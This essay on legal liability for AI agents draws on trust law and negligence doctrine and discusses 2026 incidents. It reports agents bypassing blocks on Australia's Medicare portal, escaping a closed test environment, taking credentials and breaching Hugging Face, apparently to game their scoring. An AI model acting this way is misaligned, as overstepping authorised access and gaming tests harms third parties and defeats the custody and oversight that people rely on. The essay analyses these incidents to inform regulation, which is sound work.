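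Courts already have two ways to assign liability without proving that a person intended harm. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat a person who knew that his act was almost certain to injure someone as if he had wanted the injury. Or they can ignore the person's state of mind and compare his conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI programs. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and deploy a program would be liable for failing to act reasonably.

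This is stricter than the law is with humans, and Ayres and Balkin defend the difference. Courts ask for proof of a guilty mind partly to protect freedom, because a speaker who could be punished for an honest mistake may decide to say nothing. A program has no such freedom to protect and does not withhold answers for fear of a lawsuit. But the company's lawyers may block anything risky, and users would then lose some useful answers. Ayres and Balkin answer a version of this objection by saying that the law does not excuse a malicious libel because some people would have liked to read it.

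A person or company is responsible for what an AI program does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee. They are also responsible for careless design, training or supervision, and for offering others a program that a reasonable person would know to be dangerous. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells access, each company's duty depends on its part in the work. Replacing a human agent with a machine should not lower anyone's duty of care.

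For fiduciary work, Ayres and Balkin would demand the highest standard of care. That standard covers a careless adviser but fits loyalty less well, because a company could take great care in training a booking agent to favour the airline that pays it. The solicitor in *Boardman* was honest and skilful, and he still had to hand over his profit. To apply the loyalty rules to AI, a court would have to ignore state of mind, as Ayres and Balkin propose, and also ignore how careful the company was. This would be consistent with their general principle that where the law is stricter than usual with humans, it should be equally strict with programs.

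They also sketch something close to a safe harbour. A company sued for copying could rely on a fair use defence if it had taken a series of reasonable steps, such as filtering out answers that reproduce large chunks of its training material, even if some copying got through. They compare this with a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in 2023, which would have removed the need to prove a guilty mind for breaches of securities law and excused defendants who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

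### Acts that nobody foresaw

The presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, so a developer has an obvious defence when its agent does something bizarre. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the chain of events was novel, complex or obscure. It argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility.

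Much depends on how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted which website an agent would break into on a given day, but it is easy to foresee that an agent with internet access and a question it cannot answer might break into something. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test in 19 of 122 cases. A developer that has read that report will find it hard to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

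A rule of reasonable care leaves another gap even when everybody foresees the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns its company $12 million a year and would do strangers $30 million of damage without precautions. Reasonable precautions costing $4 million cut the damage to $10 million. If the law requires only reasonable care, the company takes the precautions, keeps $8 million and owes nothing, and the strangers bear the remaining $10 million of damage. If the company must pay for all the damage, it loses $2 million a year and has to make the agent safer or stop running it. Ayres and Balkin want companies to bear the costs of the risks they impose. They list strict liability as one possible standard, but both of their worked examples, on libel and copyright, use a reasonableness standard.

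The loyalty rules mostly do not depend on foresight. A trustee cannot keep the house by proving that she never expected a conflict, and a company required to hand over commissions cannot keep one by proving that it was unexpected. Lack of foresight matters as a defence when someone seeks compensation for damage and there is no deal to undo or gain to hand over.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reject the premise that the law must treat programs as having no intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to a goal and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, they do not want to make AI systems legal persons. Whether the law recognizes an agent's intentions may make little practical difference when a company pays either way. But a court that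 had to weigh evidence of an agent's strategy would be returning to the kind of inquiry into motive that judges gave up with trustees, and the evidence would be less familiar.

There may also be nobody to sue. The Meta researcher's agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, came without safety guardrails. She was the user and apparently had also set it up. A court could ask whether the software's publishers had been careless, but they may have little money and may have earned nothing from her.

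### The tempted trustee and the thief

The ban on buying trust property works on the family friend because she will probably obey it and, if she does not, her name on the deed will show that she bought the property. The ban cannot physically stop her from taking it. If she forged the papers, sold the house to a stranger and left the country with the money, the children would be entitled to every remedy but have nobody to collect from. Legal remedies make disloyalty unprofitable only if the trustee is still there, with something to lose, when the children sue.

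Trusts therefore need other protection against thieves. Custody means that a bank or a second trustee holds the assets, so no one person can move them. An audit compares the trustee's books with someone else's records. Criminal law adds the threat of punishment for people who do not mind being sued. Only custody can prevent the loss, though a prompt audit can keep it small.

Custody has a direct equivalent for AI agents. An agent cannot use a password, a network connection or permission to edit files unless someone grants it or the agent finds a way to take it. Auditing an agent means reading its logs soon enough to act on them. Criminal law can apply only to the company and its staff.

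An agent that breaks in somewhere to finish its task, keeping nothing for itself, is like a clerk who burgles an office to find the answer to his employer's question. The no-conflict rule doesn't cover the burglary, because the clerk was trying to serve his principal. His offence is against the owner of the office, and Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey the law themselves. Such agents might be safer for outsiders, but outsiders would still need custody and audit in case the design failed.

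### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. One of the sites it visited publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks on the site were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The agent then opened files that were not public.

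OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government called the direct effects minor. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, initially said the agent's dealings with three other official sites appeared entirely normal. But according to a later timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them.

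The same timeline shows how slowly the news travelled.

| What happened | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
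| They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office heard about it | 19 September | 92 |
| The government told the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. About a week earlier, Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

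A loyalty rule would have done little here, because the agent had no commission to earn and no rival principal, and the site's refusal had already failed to stop it. Tighter custody might have helped, for instance by limiting an agent without the usual safeguards to a fixed list of sites or saved copies of them. A quicker audit could not have kept the agent out, but it could have alerted the agency to the weakness in its portal much sooner.

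### The breach of Hugging Face

The July incident involved something closer to a conflict of interest. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The agents got out, took credentials nobody had given them, and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Genasci Smith and colleagues say the agents did it to cheat on the test. METR, which investigated independently, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, not steal the answers.

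A rule forbidding agents to access anything that scores them would make this difference unimportant. But the agents were already supposed to stay inside the closed environment, and the custody failed.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it and made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. In the Medicare case, neither side noticed the breach for weeks, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of old test and training runs. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI has since said its agents affected dozens of third parties, with Hugging Face the most serious case it had identified.

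### What followed

OpenAI imposed the quickest consequences on itself. In August it announced the two-week pause in some of its training, and in September it said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Dropping the release is the nearest thing yet to removing a disloyal trustee, although it is closer to refusing to appoint one. No court or regulator ordered it, and OpenAI can decide when a later model is good enough.

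*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges. The US federal law against hacking requires proof of human intent. Mills also says that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend that law to the operators of AI agents. The article gets the date of the Medicare breach wrong, so its other details need confirming, but Ayres and Balkin described the same difficulty about intent two years earlier.

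Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics says that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether that was why the company had avoided charges.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could test models independently and fine companies that break safety rules or fail to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a new failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply to a company whose model does harm if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent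 it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The proposed offence is close to Ayres and Balkin's scheme. A prosecutor would have to prove the harm and the missing precautions, but not what the agent or anyone else intended. The offence also has the same weakness, because a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be liable under it for the remaining damage.

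Mandatory reporting would fix a simpler fault, which is that AI companies can choose whether to report breaches by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they currently have this choice, and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which is a useful safe harbour.

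But a deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the last 29 of the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email. The other 54 passed before its security team recorded the incident. A company that must report whatever it finds also has a reason not to look hard, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to search the logs. The length of the reporting period is still unclear. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and according to Head Topics, OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences in Australia for the breach in June.
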